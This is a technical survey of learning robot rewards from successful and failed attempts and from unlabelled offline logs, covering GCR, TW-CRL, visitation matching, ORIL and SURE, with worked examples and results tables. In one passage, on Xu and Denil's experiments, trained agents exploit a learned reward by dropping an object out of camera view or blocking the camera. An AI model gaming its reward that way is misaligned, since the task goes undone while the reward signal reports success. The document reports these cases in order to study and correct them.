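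Contrasting successes with failures is hardest when the failures are partly right. Shiarlis and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid where a robot had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. The failed demonstrations also reached the target, but they sought out the obstacle. They found that their method, which learned from both kinds of demonstration, still earned more true reward than one that learned from successes alone. In a version where the failed demonstrations only collided with the obstacle, the advantage remained when the successes covered 2,000 starting positions and the failures only five.

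They also used 47 recordings of a person steering a telepresence robot politely around people. For safety, they made the 59 failures in a simulator, by running into people, following them or standing beside them. Nobody knows the true reward for politeness, so they fitted one reward to each set and treated these as the true rewards. The method then scored better on the polite reward and about equally well on the rude one. This is evidence that failures help to recover a reward, but no robot acted on the result, so it doesn't show that they make a robot more polite. The method also needs a model of how the world responds to actions and a list of features (1,401 for this task), which is hard to supply for a robot that learns from images.

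### Teaching a measure of progress to recognise failure

Newer methods learn their own features from images. Some start from videos of successes and learn a measure of progress. Progress is harder to judge than success because, as *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out, it depends on what has happened so far and isn't directly visible in a single image.

Biza, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards*, build on one such measure, called value-implicit pre-training (VIP). A network scores the similarity S(o; g) between a video frame o and an image g of the goal. Training minimises

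L = −(1 − γ) E[S(o₀; g)] + log E[exp(S(o; g) − δ(o) − γS(o′; g))]

where o₀ is an opening frame, o and o′ are consecutive frames, and δ marks goal frames. The first term raises the scores of opening frames. The second penalises a frame that scores higher than the discounted score of the frame after it. Balancing the two produces a score that rises through a successful video.

But a network that has seen only successes can recognise the wrong thing. In one example it gave a high score to an arm in exactly the right final pose but without the cube it was supposed to lift. Biza and colleagues observe that agents tend to find such states because they are easier to reach than the goal. Their method, Goal-Contrastive Rewards (GCR), adds two terms to the loss:

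−ω₁S(g; g′) + ω₂S(g; g₋)

Here g′ is another image of success and g₋ comes from the final frames of a recent failed attempt. The first term draws images of success together, and the second pushes the failures away from them. When the arm reaches the right pose without the cube, the attempt fails, so its last frames become negatives and the score of that pose drops.

GCR rewards changes in the score. It rescales S to a *potential* Φ between 0 and 1, and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the sparse reward for each move from s to s′. In theory Φ is about γ to the power of the number of steps remaining. With γ = 0.98, that's 0.36 at 50 steps from the goal and 0.82 at ten, so covering those forty steps earns 0.45 and going back loses it again. Hovering near the goal earns nothing. (Exact shaping of this kind uses γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). GCR's version leaves a small profit for going back and forth. At the agent's discount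 factor of 0.96, gaining 0.5 and losing it on the next step still nets 0.02.)

Biza and colleagues ran GCR four times on each of four simulated arm tasks, with 20 success videos for three tasks and 100 for the fourth. With GCR, the agent learned to pick up a cube, lift a block and move a can in all four runs, and to stack blocks in one run. With the VIP score alone, it solved only the lifting task, even when the team kept training the score on the agent's new data, so the improvement came from the contrast with failures and not just from fresh data. Using Φ(s′) as the reward instead of the change in Φ worked about as well on the two easier tasks and much worse on the other two.

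GCR also helped a learner that had full demonstrations, including actions. It raised the average return from 28 to 307 with one demonstration of lifting, and from 0 to 89 with 20 demonstrations of moving the can. With five demonstrations of lifting or cube picking, the sparse reward did about as well as GCR. Real robots trained with GCR learned to open a drawer, lift a soft toy and open a kettle in one to two hours per task, while the sparse reward alone did not succeed. Separate GCR runs found four different ways to open the drawer, whereas the learner that relied on demonstrations always copied the one it had seen.

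Other reward models also benefit from failures. *DenseReward* (2026) reports that removing simulated failed trajectories from its training data raised the average error in its progress scores from 0.081 to 0.131. *ProgressFlip* (2026) warns against using expert videos played backwards as failures, because they don't show how robots really fail and lead models to overrate unfamiliar states. Failed examples may not be essential, however, since *Dream2Reward* (2026) separates success from failure without them, by comparing each observed movement with the one that a successful attempt would make next.

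### Weighting each step by how late it comes

*TW-CRL* (time-weighted contrastive reward learning; Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) labels individual steps directly. It focuses mainly on *trap states*, from which every action leads only to other trap states. A robot that has pushed its object off the table is in a trap state, but a sparse reward still gives it zero, as it did before the object fell. The method treats the last state of every failed attempt as a trap state, even if the agent merely ran out of time.

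They assume that the end of an attempt says most about its outcome. For an attempt of T steps, the weight of step t is

w(t) = 1 − (1 − f(t))ᵗ, where f(t) = (e^(αt) − 1)/(e^(αT) − 1)

The weight w(t) rises to 1 at the last step, and a larger α concentrates it nearer the end. Every state in a success gets the label +w(t), and every state in a failure gets −w(t). Training adjusts a network r(s) to minimise the average of (r(s) − label)². If a state has several labels, the best prediction is their average.

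With four steps and α = 1, the weights are 0.03, 0.22, 0.73 and 1. The hall is the second step of all ten logged attempts, so its reward is

(4 × 0.224 − 6 × 0.224)/10 = −0.045

It is negative only because failures outnumber successes there. The doorway appears only in successes and gets +0.73, and the goal gets +1. The ledge is the third and fourth step of every failure, so it gets −0.87, the average of −0.73 and −1.

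The weight w(t) is better understood as a curve that the designer can tune than as a probability. Li and colleagues interpret it as the probability that the agent has already reached the trap or the goal by step t, but the formula applies the chance f(t) to all t steps, and the chance was lower at the earlier ones. Using each step's own chance would give 0.45 at the third step instead of 0.73. If the formula uses raw step numbers, the settings for the mazes below (α = 2, T = 300) keep the weight under 1 per cent until the last six steps. The method would then be close to labelling final states, except that it also gives traps negative rewards, which is useful.

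Training begins with successful demonstrations. The agent trains on the learned reward, the program adds its new successes and failures to the data, and the reward network trains again. Unlike VICE, this method does not treat the agent's successes as failures. The table compares its average final return over five runs with that of the best of six other methods on each task. Higher returns are better.

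| Task | TW-CRL | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 273 | 208 |
| Maze with traps and a shortcut | 253 | 196 |
| Maze with traps, no shortcut | 201 | 114 |
| Car on a hill | 94.2 | 94.0 |
| Humanoid standing (thousands) | 145 | 135 |
| Four-legged walker (hundreds) | 24.3 | 18.7 |
| Arm reaching | −5.98 | −5.97 |
| Arm pushing | −34.9 | −76.1 |

The gains are large in the maze and pushing tasks but absent in the car and reaching tasks. In one maze, the agent could also learn to take a shortcut through a gap in a wall that no demonstration had shown. When the goal could appear in any cell, TW-CRL's return fell to 221. A standard learner with no demonstrations scored 168, and the other learned rewards all scored below 168.

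On the two trap mazes, using both successes and failures worked better than using either alone, although failures alone still beat the standard learner. Replacing the time weights with constant labels of +1 and −1 slowed learning in both mazes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't suit repetitive movement such as running, where late steps look like early ones, and that a designer has to tune it for each new task. In *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, Wu and Cao (2025) also use failures alone, rewarding an agent only for being unlike past failures, and report results competitive with existing methods.

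### Comparing how often successes and failures take a step

Tsao and colleagues replace time with frequency in a method called success visitation matching. For each step h of an attempt, let w⁺ be the share of past successes that were in state s and took action a at that step, and w⁻ the same share for failures. The reward is

r(s, a) = outcome reward + λ × clip(log(w⁺/w⁻))

Clipping keeps the logarithm between −β and β, and λ scales the bonus. When there are many possible states, the odds from a classifier trained on equal numbers of steps from successes and failures give the ratio. After each attempt, the program adds the steps to the success or failure data according to the true outcome and updates the classifier.

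Using states alone, the rewards for the ten attempts are as follows, before the factor λ and the outcome reward.

| Place | TW-CRL (α = 1) | Visitation matching |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.006 | 0 |
| Hall | −0.045 | 0 |
| Doorway | +0.73 | +β |
| Ledge | −0.87 | −β |
| Goal | +1 | +β |

All successful and failed attempts pass through the start and the hall, so the ratio there is 1 and its logarithm is 0, however many failures are recorded. Adding actions lets the bonus distinguish between the two choices in the hall, where the outcome was decided. Every successful attempt turned towards the doorway and no failed attempt did, so that turn gets a bonus of +β immediately, while the turn towards the ledge gets −β.

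Without clipping, the expected total reward of a policy π is

P(success) + λ × Σₕ [KL(wπ ‖ w⁻) − KL(wπ ‖ w⁺)]

where wπ describes the policy's own visits at step h and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The agent therefore gains by behaving unlike past failures and like past successes. Clipping is necessary because the divergence becomes infinite as soon as the policy does something that one of the data sets never contains.

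Tsao and colleagues prove that if each action always has the same result, any policy that maximises the reward with the bonus included also maximises the probability of success, for every data set and all positive λ and β. Once success is impossible, no past successful attempt can have passed through the same position, because it would have shown a way to succeed from there. Every remaining step therefore earns −λβ, the lowest possible bonus. If success is still possible, the agent can earn at least that much per step plus 1 for succeeding, so giving up that chance earns less.

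The theorem's guarantee covers success but not speed, and the method doesn't encourage exploration. By convention, it gives −β to steps that no past attempt has taken, so in its exact form it scores an untried shortcut as low as a known dead end. MURAL instead scores unfamiliar states near one half.

The team tested visitation matching on robot policies that had already learned from demonstrations. One learning algorithm chose the normally random noise that the policy turns into actions, and the other added small corrections to the actions. The initial policies succeeded between 1 and 55 per cent of the time on 16 simulated kitchen tasks. With visitation matching, the average success rate for each kitchen passed 80 per cent under both algorithms. The team also fine-tuned π₀, a model with 3.3 billion parameters that turns images and instructions into robot movements, on four tasks where it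 initially succeeded 10 to 30 per cent of the time. With visitation matching, π₀ reached 90 per cent in roughly half as many steps as with the outcome reward alone.

In experiments on a real arm, a person marked the successes, and each training run took an hour to an hour and a half. The arm learned to put a toy corn cob in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth, with success rates above 80 per cent. With the outcome reward alone, it did not improve at the first two tasks. In a simulated task, the agent learned more slowly when the researchers mixed successes into the failure set, so that the classifier compared successes with a more neutral set than failures alone.

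### Unfair blame, uneven progress and bad luck

Contrastive rewards can penalise good steps because the attempt later failed. This often does little harm. The hall's −0.045 doesn't mislead the agent, because every logged route passes through it. The problem is more serious when failures greatly outnumber successes. Suppose two of 100 attempts succeed, and the robot brings the book to the slot in both successes and in 49 of the 98 failures. Reaching the slot is progress, since half the failures never get that far. But TW-CRL averages two positive labels with 49 negative ones and gives the slot about −0.92 × w(t). Visitation matching compares the share of successes that reach the slot (100 per cent) with the share of failures that do (50 per cent), and gives it log 2, or about +0.69.

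Li and colleagues state that unequal numbers of successes and failures only rescale their reward, but in this example the imbalance reverses its sign. Giving successes and failures equal total weight would change TW-CRL's figure to +0.33 × w(t). Tsao and colleagues found that such balancing made little difference on average in one kitchen, but three of its seven tasks improved properly only with balancing. Balancing does not help a good route that has not yet succeeded. If the agent fails nine tenths of the way along it, the steps already taken count against the route until another attempt succeeds.

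Using elapsed time to label progress also introduces errors. In *UR-VC*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied 150 recordings of a two-armed robot flattening and folding clothes. In one, the robot smooths the garment, then its grasp slips and wrinkles it again, while the elapsed time keeps rising. They corrected each frame's time label by averaging the labels of similar frames from other recordings. By this estimate, 13.4 per cent of frames came just before a loss of progress. The corrected labels still had a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed time, partly because the method allows only limited corrections. Elapsed time seems to track progress well over a whole attempt but poorly over the next second or two.

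Even successful demonstrations can contain hesitation or overshooting that leaves a later frame farther from success than an earlier one, according to *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026). Time is still a useful measure of progress because it needs no extra labelling. *TimeRewarder* (2025) derives rewards from expert videos without any action labels, and time is probably most reliable in recordings like those. It's less reliable in an agent's own failures. If the robot runs out of time just short of the goal, TW-CRL puts its strongest negative label on a state that is close to the goal. GCR has a similar problem with near misses, because it draws its negatives from the final frames of failed attempts.

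Another problem arises when the same action can have different results by chance, because the theorem for visitation matching no longer holds. In an invented example, 50 of 100 attempts succeed. Ten attempts use the stairs, of which nine succeed and one ends in an immediate fall. Ten use the lift, of which eight succeed and two fail at the last moment because the doors jam. The rest take worse routes. Each attempt consists of a choice of route, ten steps of travel and a final step, and the bonus uses β = 1 and λ = 0.1.

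Both choices earn the maximum bonus of 1. On the stairs, the agent averages 0.8 per step, because one time in ten it is lying at the bottom and earns −1. In the lift, it earns 1 for each of the ten steps, because attempts that later fail look the same as successful ones until the end. The final step averages 0.8 for the stairs and 0.6 for the lift. The total reward is 0.9 + 0.98 = 1.88 for the stairs and 0.8 + 1.16 = 1.96 for the lift. The agent therefore prefers the lift, although the stairs succeed more often.

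Visitation matching still worked on real robots, which aren't strictly deterministic either, so this failure may be uncommon when actions mostly have predictable results. Chance can also leave little difference between successful and failed attempts. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives the example of two options that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time. If the data contain both equally often, their success-to-failure log ratios are only −0.02 and +0.02. For contrastive losses applied directly to a policy, Sarangi and Sinha prove guarantees for single decisions that fail in some longer tasks.

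### What the true outcome reward still does

GCR and visitation matching add their learned reward to the true outcome reward instead of replacing it. A false positive can then give the agent a bonus, but not the reward for success. In GCR, the bonuses over an episode add up to the final potential minus the initial one, which can't exceed 1. In the simulated tasks, the sparse reward is 1 for each step spent at the goal, so an agent that has found the goal has little incentive to choose a state that only looks like success.

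The bonus in visitation matching has no such overall limit. With the λ of 0.05 and the clipping value of 20 that Tsao and colleagues used in the kitchens, it can reach 1 on every step, the same as the reward for success. An agent could in principle collect it repeatedly by staying at a doorway. The exact method prevents this by counting visits separately for each step. In the logged attempts, the doorway is a good place to be at step 3, but no attempt was there at step 4, so staying earns −β. The practical version uses one classifier for all steps, and adding the step number didn't improve its average performance.

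The true outcome also protects the practical version because it determines whether each attempt is added to the successes or the failures. If an agent lingers at the doorway, it fails, its attempt is added to the failures, and the doorway's ratio falls. TW-CRL has this second protection but not the first, because it leaves the true reward out of training.

Neither protection ensures that the agent finds the goal. The outcome reward is zero until the first success, so if a poor bonus leads the agent to the wrong place, the agent gets no signal that something better exists. Both protections also fail if the outcome labels are wrong, because a false success would earn the full reward and train the classifier to give high scores to the steps that led to it. This could have happened in Biza and colleagues' experiments on real robots, where pretrained vision models labelled whether the drawer was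 open or the toy had been lifted, and a language model gave a yes-or-no label for the kettle. A person can label an hour of practice more reliably, but cannot easily label thousands of old recordings.

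## How can a reward be learned from stored data when most attempts have no label?

A laboratory that has run robots for years may have thousands of recorded attempts but know the outcome of only a few. Offline relabelling makes the rest usable by assigning them rewards from a learned reward model. The agent makes no new attempts that could expose the model's mistakes, so the method has to limit their effect in advance.

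### From a few demonstrations to a policy

Offline Reinforced Imitation Learning (ORIL), a method by Żołna and colleagues, starts from a small set of successful demonstrations and a large store of unlabelled attempts, which may include successes, failures and attempts at other tasks.

1. Train a reward model R(s) to tell states in the demonstrations from states in the unlabelled attempts.
2. Write the model's output onto every stored step, including the steps of the demonstrations.
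3. Train a policy on all the data with an offline reinforcement learning algorithm.

In its simplest form, step 1 minimises the usual cross-entropy,

loss = E_E[−log R(s)] + E_U[−log(1 − R(s))]

where E_E is an average over the steps of the demonstrations and E_U an average over the unlabelled steps. If p_E(s) and p_U(s) are the shares of those steps spent in state s, the best score is p_E/(p_E + p_U), by the same derivation as for a goal classifier.

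Suppose two of the four successes in the ten logged attempts serve as demonstrations and the other eight attempts have no label. A quarter of the demonstration steps are in each of the start, the hall, the doorway and the goal. Of the 32 unlabelled steps, eight (0.25) are in the hall and two (0.0625) are at the doorway. The hall scores 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, and the doorway scores 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8.

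The goal also scores only 0.8, even though success is defined as reaching it, because two unlabelled attempts ended there and the loss counts them as failures.

### Correcting for the hidden successes

Positive-unlabelled learning removes this error if the designer knows η, the share of successes among the unlabelled attempts. Assume that the unlabelled successes look like the demonstrations. The unlabelled data is then a mixture of successes and failures,

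p_U = η p_E + (1 − η) p_F

where p_F describes the failures. Nobody has labelled any failures, but rearranging gives (1 − η) p_F = p_U − η p_E, and both terms on the right are available. Substituting this into the loss for a classifier of successes against failures gives

loss = η E_E[−log R] + E_U[−log(1 − R)] − η E_E[−log(1 − R)]

The last term cancels the penalty that the middle term wrongly imposes on successes. The contribution of a single state is

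−η p_E log R − (p_U − η p_E) log(1 − R)

and setting its derivative to zero gives

R*(s) = η p_E(s) / p_U(s)

This is the share of unlabelled visits to the state that came from successful attempts. In the example, η is 2/8 = 0.25. The hall's score is also 0.25, because two of the eight unlabelled attempts that passed through it succeeded.

| Place | p_E | p_U | Plain contrast | Corrected, η = 0.25 | Corrected, η = 0.5 |
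|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Hall | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Doorway | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.8 | 1 | No minimum |
| Ledge | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.8 | 1 | No minimum |

The correction keeps states in the same order, because both formulas rise with p_E/p_U, but it changes the relative sizes of their rewards. A step at the goal earns as much reward as 1.6 steps in the hall under the plain contrast, and as much as four after the correction. This difference matters when an agent adds up rewards over a long episode.

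The assumption that unlabelled successes resemble the demonstrations can easily fail. If both demonstrators entered through the doorway but the unlabelled successes were all entries through a window, the window would score 0 because it appears in no demonstration. Żołna and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing demonstrations at random from the successes in the log, but a human expert's demonstrations may look quite different from a robot's own successes.

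### When the loss has no minimum

With η = 0.5 instead of 0.25, the doorway's p_U − η p_E becomes 0.0625 − 0.125 = −0.0625. Its contribution to the loss is then

−0.125 log R + 0.0625 log(1 − R)

This is −0.29 at R = 0.99 and −0.58 at R = 0.9999, and it falls without limit as R approaches 1. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by pushing R at the doorway closer to 1, whatever the value of R elsewhere.

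Camera images cause the same problem even when η is correct. No two frames are identical, so a flexible network can treat each demonstration frame as a state that never occurs in the unlabelled data. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, showed this by training a network to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones. The estimated loss on the training data fell below zero, which is impossible for a real loss of that kind. On new digits, the network ended up worse than one trained on just 100 labelled even digits and 50 labelled odd ones.

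The last two terms of the corrected loss together estimate the loss on failures, which can't be negative. Kiryo and colleagues therefore put a floor under them:

loss = η E_E[−log R] + max(0, E_U[−log(1 − R)] − η E_E[−log(1 − R)])

When the estimate drops too far below zero on a small batch of data, the algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction to undo some of the overfitting. With this change, the same network had the lowest loss of all on new digits.

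However, the floor doesn't correct for a wrong η. In the building with η = 0.5, a model could score the start and the hall 0.99 and the doorway and the goal 0.9999. It would hardly distinguish the hall from the goal, yet its total loss would be only 0.003, because the extreme scores for the doorway and the goal would exactly offset the penalty for the start and the hall.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, saw a similar pattern when they varied η in a simulated lifting task. The model classified all trajectories as successes when η was high and as failures when it was low. The best policy came from η = 0.5, but they note that the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations.

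ORIL uses the version without the floor, so its loss can fall without limit, but a final layer keeps the reward between 0 and 1. It sets η to 0.5 for every task. Żołna and colleagues report that only about a quarter of their robot episodes succeeded, which would make 0.5 about twice the true value. However, each success had a one in 16 chance of becoming a demonstration, so their 161 to 298 demonstrations imply that 32 to 60 per cent of the 8,000 episodes succeeded, which suggests a smaller error.

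### The same loss for an agent that keeps practising

Xu and Denil developed their method for agents that collect new data. VICE treats the agent's attempts as failures, so the goal's score falls as the agent improves. Under Xu and Denil's method the score need not fall, because the attempts are treated as unlabelled. When the agent spends 85 per cent of its steps at the goal, the corrected loss gives the goal a score of 0.85 × 1/0.85 = 1, compared with 0.54 under VICE.

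Under that calculation, η should rise from near zero to 0.85 as the agent learns. Xu and Denil kept it fixed, which they describe as not strictly correct, but it worked well in their tests. They ran each method five times on three simulated tasks, with rewards learned from camera images. A two-legged walker learned to walk with every method. On the object-lifting task, the corrected loss with the floor brought the agent close to expert performance and beat a standard adversarial method that used the same image distortions. On the task of stacking two cubes, it beat the standard method by a wide margin but didn't reach the best possible performance.

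They also tested both classifiers on demonstrations not used in training. The standard classifier kept recognising its training demonstrations but increasingly rejected the new ones, so it had memorised particular recordings. The corrected classifier accepted both throughout.

Xu and Denil also used the same loss to decide where to trust a reward model trained on annotated states. They trained a second classifier with the annotated states as positives and the agent's own states as unlabelled, and gave the agent no reward wherever this classifier's output was below 0.5. In the lifting task, an agent trained on the reward model alone dropped the object while its gripper was outside the camera's view and kept collecting reward. In the stacking task, an agent blocked the camera's view of all the objects. The second classifier removed the reward in both cases, and in lifting the agent then did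 about as well as one trained on the true reward.

### Stopping the model from recognising the demonstrations

A reward model can score perfectly on its training data by memorising the few demonstrations and giving everything else a reward of zero. One of ORIL's two general precautions against this is to distort the images at random during training, so that the model never sees exactly the same frame twice. In their version, Xu and Denil changed the brightness, contrast and colour, cropped and flipped the images, and added noise.

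The other precaution is to train the reward model on only half of the unlabelled attempts, while the policy learns from all of them. A reward model that has memorised an unlabelled success as a failure will keep giving it low rewards, but it can't have memorised attempts it wasn't trained on.

Neither precaution removes a visual cue that runs through the whole data set, such as a lamp in every demonstration. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* addresses such cues with a method called TRAIL. The opening frames of an attempt contain almost no useful behaviour, so a model that can tell the opening frames of demonstrations from those of other attempts must be using something irrelevant. TRAIL reverses the loss on those frames during training, which makes the model unlearn the cue.

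In one test of TRAIL, the expert's gripper was a different colour from the agent's. The standard adversarial method got worse at lifting a block, while the agent trained with TRAIL did better than the expert. The original version of TRAIL restarts an attempt when the classifier's score stays above its median so far for ten steps in a row, so that the supposed failures include few successes.

ORIL has no new attempts to restart, so its version keeps only the constraint. It compares the average scores of the first ten frames in the demonstrations and in the other attempts, and reverses the loss on those frames if the demonstrations score higher. But this check would miss a cue that appears only later in an attempt, such as a different object in the final scene.

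### Why the policy stays close to the data

Even with a good reward model, an offline agent can exploit errors in its own value estimates. Ordinary off-policy algorithms use a *critic*, a network that estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, and push the policy towards the action with the highest estimate. That action may not appear in the stored data, so its estimate may be wrong. An agent that keeps practising would try the action and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't.

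ORIL instead uses an algorithm that Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Critic Regularized Regression*, designed for offline learning. The policy π learns by copying stored actions, as in behaviour cloning, but it skips those that the critic rates no better than the policy's own choice. Training minimises

loss = E[−log π(a|s) × 1(Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s)))]

where the average runs over all stored steps and the last factor is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The learned reward affects the policy only through the critic.

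In the hall, the log contains four turns towards the doorway and six towards the ledge. With the corrected rewards and no discounting, a turn towards the doorway leads to a total reward of 1 + 1 = 2 from the next two places, while a turn towards the ledge leads to none. A policy that still sometimes chooses the ledge has a value between 0 and 2, so training makes the policy copy the four turns towards the doorway and ignore the other six. Plain behaviour cloning on all ten attempts would choose the ledge 60 per cent of the time.

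The log contains no step into the cellar, so training never makes that step more likely, even if the reward model would score the cellar 1. Wang and colleagues prove that their method chooses only actions found in the data when a table holds a separate entry for every state and action. A neural network can still generalise to actions slightly outside the data.

The policy can combine the beginning of one stored attempt with the end of another, but it can't learn an action that nobody took. The filter also doesn't correct the reward model's false positives on logged attempts. If the reward model scored the ledge high enough, the policy would copy the six failures.

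Using a critic also avoids giving credit for luck. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one lever gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability and another always gives 0.9. Two thirds of the stored actions pull the first lever. A method that weights each action by the reward that followed it would favour the first lever, because some of those pulls earned 1. An accurate critic estimates the levers' values as 0.5 and 0.9, so the policy copies only the pulls of the second lever.

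Two experiments suggest that the choice of offline algorithm matters a great deal. Żołna and colleagues tried a standard adversarial method with D4PG, an ordinary off-policy learner, and its returns were close to zero. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, by a related team, compares D4PG with critic-regularised regression on the same four robot tasks. With the true reward, D4PG did reasonably well on two tasks and had some success on the other two. With a learned reward, it failed completely, while critic-regularised regression stayed close to its results with the true reward. The team suspects that copying stored actions makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the reward, but says this needs more study.

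### How well ORIL worked

In the main test, a simulated robot arm observed its workspace through 64×64-pixel images. Each task had 8,000 recorded episodes of 400 steps. The true reward was 1 for each step when the task was complete, and the team used it only to choose the demonstrations and to train the comparison agent in the last row of the table. The figures in the table are average returns over three training runs.

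| Training | Box | Insertion | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all data | 158 | 146 | 103 | 210 |
| Cloning, demonstrations only | 180 | 139 | 181 | 129 |
| Flat rewards | 302 | 100 | 58 | 208 |
| Plain contrast | 303 | 241 | 173 | 232 |
| Contrast with TRAIL | 295 | 266 | 224 | 178 |
| Contrast with positive-unlabelled loss | 305 | 260 | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 325 | 302 | 312 | 300 |

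Żołna and colleagues treat the version with the positive-unlabelled loss as standard and report that it outperforms behaviour cloning by 20 to 100 per cent. The gain is 18 to 78 per cent over the better form of cloning on each task. The agent earned 86 to 94 per cent of the return available with the true reward on three tasks, but only 69 per cent on Slide.

Flat rewards give 1 to every step of a demonstration and 0 to every unlabelled step, without training a reward model. SQIL, an earlier method for practising agents, uses the same constants. Flat rewards worked as well as ORIL on Box but did worse than both forms of cloning on Insertion and Slide. A reward model that had memorised its training data would produce these same rewards, so these results show why memorisation is worth preventing.

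The positive-unlabelled loss mattered less than its place in the theory suggests. On Insertion and Slide, replacing flat rewards with a plain contrast added 141 and 115 points, and the positive-unlabelled loss added another 19 and 41. TRAIL did slightly better still on those two tasks but made stacking much worse. The simulated demonstrations came from the same logs as the other attempts, so there were probably few irrelevant visual differences for TRAIL to remove.

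The team also tested nine control tasks that gave the agent joint positions instead of images, with 1 to 53 demonstrations. ORIL did better than cloning on five, about equally well on three and worse on one. It still beat cloning when the cloning agent could use all the successful episodes, ten times as many as ORIL had.

To see whether poor data would do harm, the researchers doubled the data set for four of these tasks by adding attempts from bad policies.

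| Task | ORIL, before | ORIL, after | Cloning, before | Cloning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger turning an object | 406 | 446 | 250 | 200 |
| Swimming fish | 518 | 448 | 458 | 349 |
| Running humanoid | 349 | 254 | 296 | 217 |
| Walking | 829 | 836 | 396 | 248 |

The filter seems to have removed the bad actions in the finger and walking tasks. On the humanoid task, ORIL lost 27 per cent of its return, about the same proportion as cloning, so ORIL's robustness depends on the task. Cloning can also use filtered data. In *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning*, Wang, McCarthy and colleagues first use positive-unlabelled learning to pick out the good trajectories in a log of mixed quality.

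### Labels for episodes or for steps

ORIL treats every step of a demonstration as a positive example, including the steps before the robot has done anything useful. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* tests a simple improvement called time-guided reward. This method labels each demonstration's steps as failures up to a time t₀ and as successes afterwards, and treats all unlabelled steps as failures. With t₀ set after the second step in the building, the hall scores 0 because it no longer has positive labels, while the doorway still scores at least 0.8.

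The choice of t₀ is crude because demonstrations don't all succeed at the same moment, so the team refined the labels in several rounds. They split the data into two halves, trained a reward model on each, and used each model's predictions as new labels for the other half. This prevents a model from repeating labels it has memorised. The refined method was among the best on all four robot tasks, and refinement made the results less dependent on the original settings.

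They compared this with asking people to mark every step. The episode-level methods used 181 to 371 successful episodes per task, and the step-level methods used 16 to 47 marked episodes. A reward model trained only on those 16 to 47 episodes often did no better than behaviour cloning. Adding the unlabelled attempts to its training data as failures brought the agent close to its performance with the true reward. With those attempts included, even eight times as many step labels made little difference.

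However, the comparison doesn't count the other 59 to 101 episodes per task that the team annotated to choose between versions of each reward model. For the step-level methods, that was more than the training set. Someone with only 16 annotated episodes would have less information for making that choice.

The extra annotations did show which measures of a reward model help predict the return of the policy trained with it. Accuracy and recall (the share of real successes that the model finds) were poor guides because successful steps were rare. Precision and two measures that combine it with recall correlated with the policy's return, but not closely enough to identify the best model. Reward models with very good scores reliably produced good policies, but some models with poor scores also produced good policies. In the insertion task, for example, several low-scoring ORIL models gave the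 agent a useful signal.

The same procedure can also use other kinds of label. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) learns a reward from human preferences, labels the stored data with it and then trains a policy offline. It doesn't need examples of ideal behaviour, and on a standard benchmark its agents did about as well as agents trained with the true reward.

### Choosing which steps to label

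Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, study which parts of a log are worth a person's time to label when an agent can see the reward in only a limited number of states and receives zero everywhere else. If the true reward in the building is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, one label at the goal is enough, and labels on the other four places change nothing. In their experiments, the most useful labels led the agent along the best routes or helped it get back after a mistake.

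The designer doesn't know in advance where those states are. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, collect labels one at a time and use each answer to improve a reward model, which then scores the rest of the log. They make the model deliberately pessimistic by subtracting a multiple of its uncertainty σ from its estimate:

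reward = max(0, estimate − ασ)

When each place has a separate score and every label there is 1, a standard version of this model estimates the score as n/(n + 1) after n labels, with an uncertainty of 1/√(n + 1). If α = 1, the reward is 0 after one label, 0.35 after four and 0.89 after 99. A place with no labels gets a reward of 0, whereas MURAL would score it near one half. An offline agent can't visit the place to find out, so it does better to assume the reward there is low.

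Assuming that rewards and movements depend linearly on known features, Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ (a term fixed by the stored data) + (2α/(1 − γ)) × √(average of σ²)

The average is over the states and actions that the best policy would visit. More labels can't reduce the first term, because they don't add attempts to the log. They can reduce the second term, but only if they lower the uncertainty at states and actions that a good policy would visit.

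Nobody knows the best policy before training, so their method, SURE, estimates which states matter. It labels the step with the highest value of

ρ × σ²/(1 + σ²)

where ρ is larger for steps from which the current policy tends to reach states it values highly. The formula also gives some weight to steps that are common in the log, in case the current values are wrong. After each answer, the program retrains the reward model and the policy and chooses again. Unlike RAQ, which asks about the highest-scoring state, SURE also considers how much the model has left to learn.

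The table shows how many labels an agent needed to reach 95 per cent of the return it would get with every stored step labelled. The results are averages over 50 trials, and the counts are approximate.

| Task | Stored steps | Labels chosen by SURE | Labels chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 2,000,000 | 4,000 (0.20%) | 45,000 (2.25%) |
| Large maze | 4,000,000 | 6,000 (0.15%) | 115,000 (2.88%) |
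| Two-legged runner | 200,000 | 1,400 (0.71%) | 14,000 (7.06%) |

SURE needed 1.6 to 4.3 times fewer labels than the best alternative on each task. Choosing steps only for their uncertainty worked fairly well for the runner but badly in the large maze, where many uncertain places were irrelevant to reaching the goal. SURE also beat random choice with two other offline learning algorithms.

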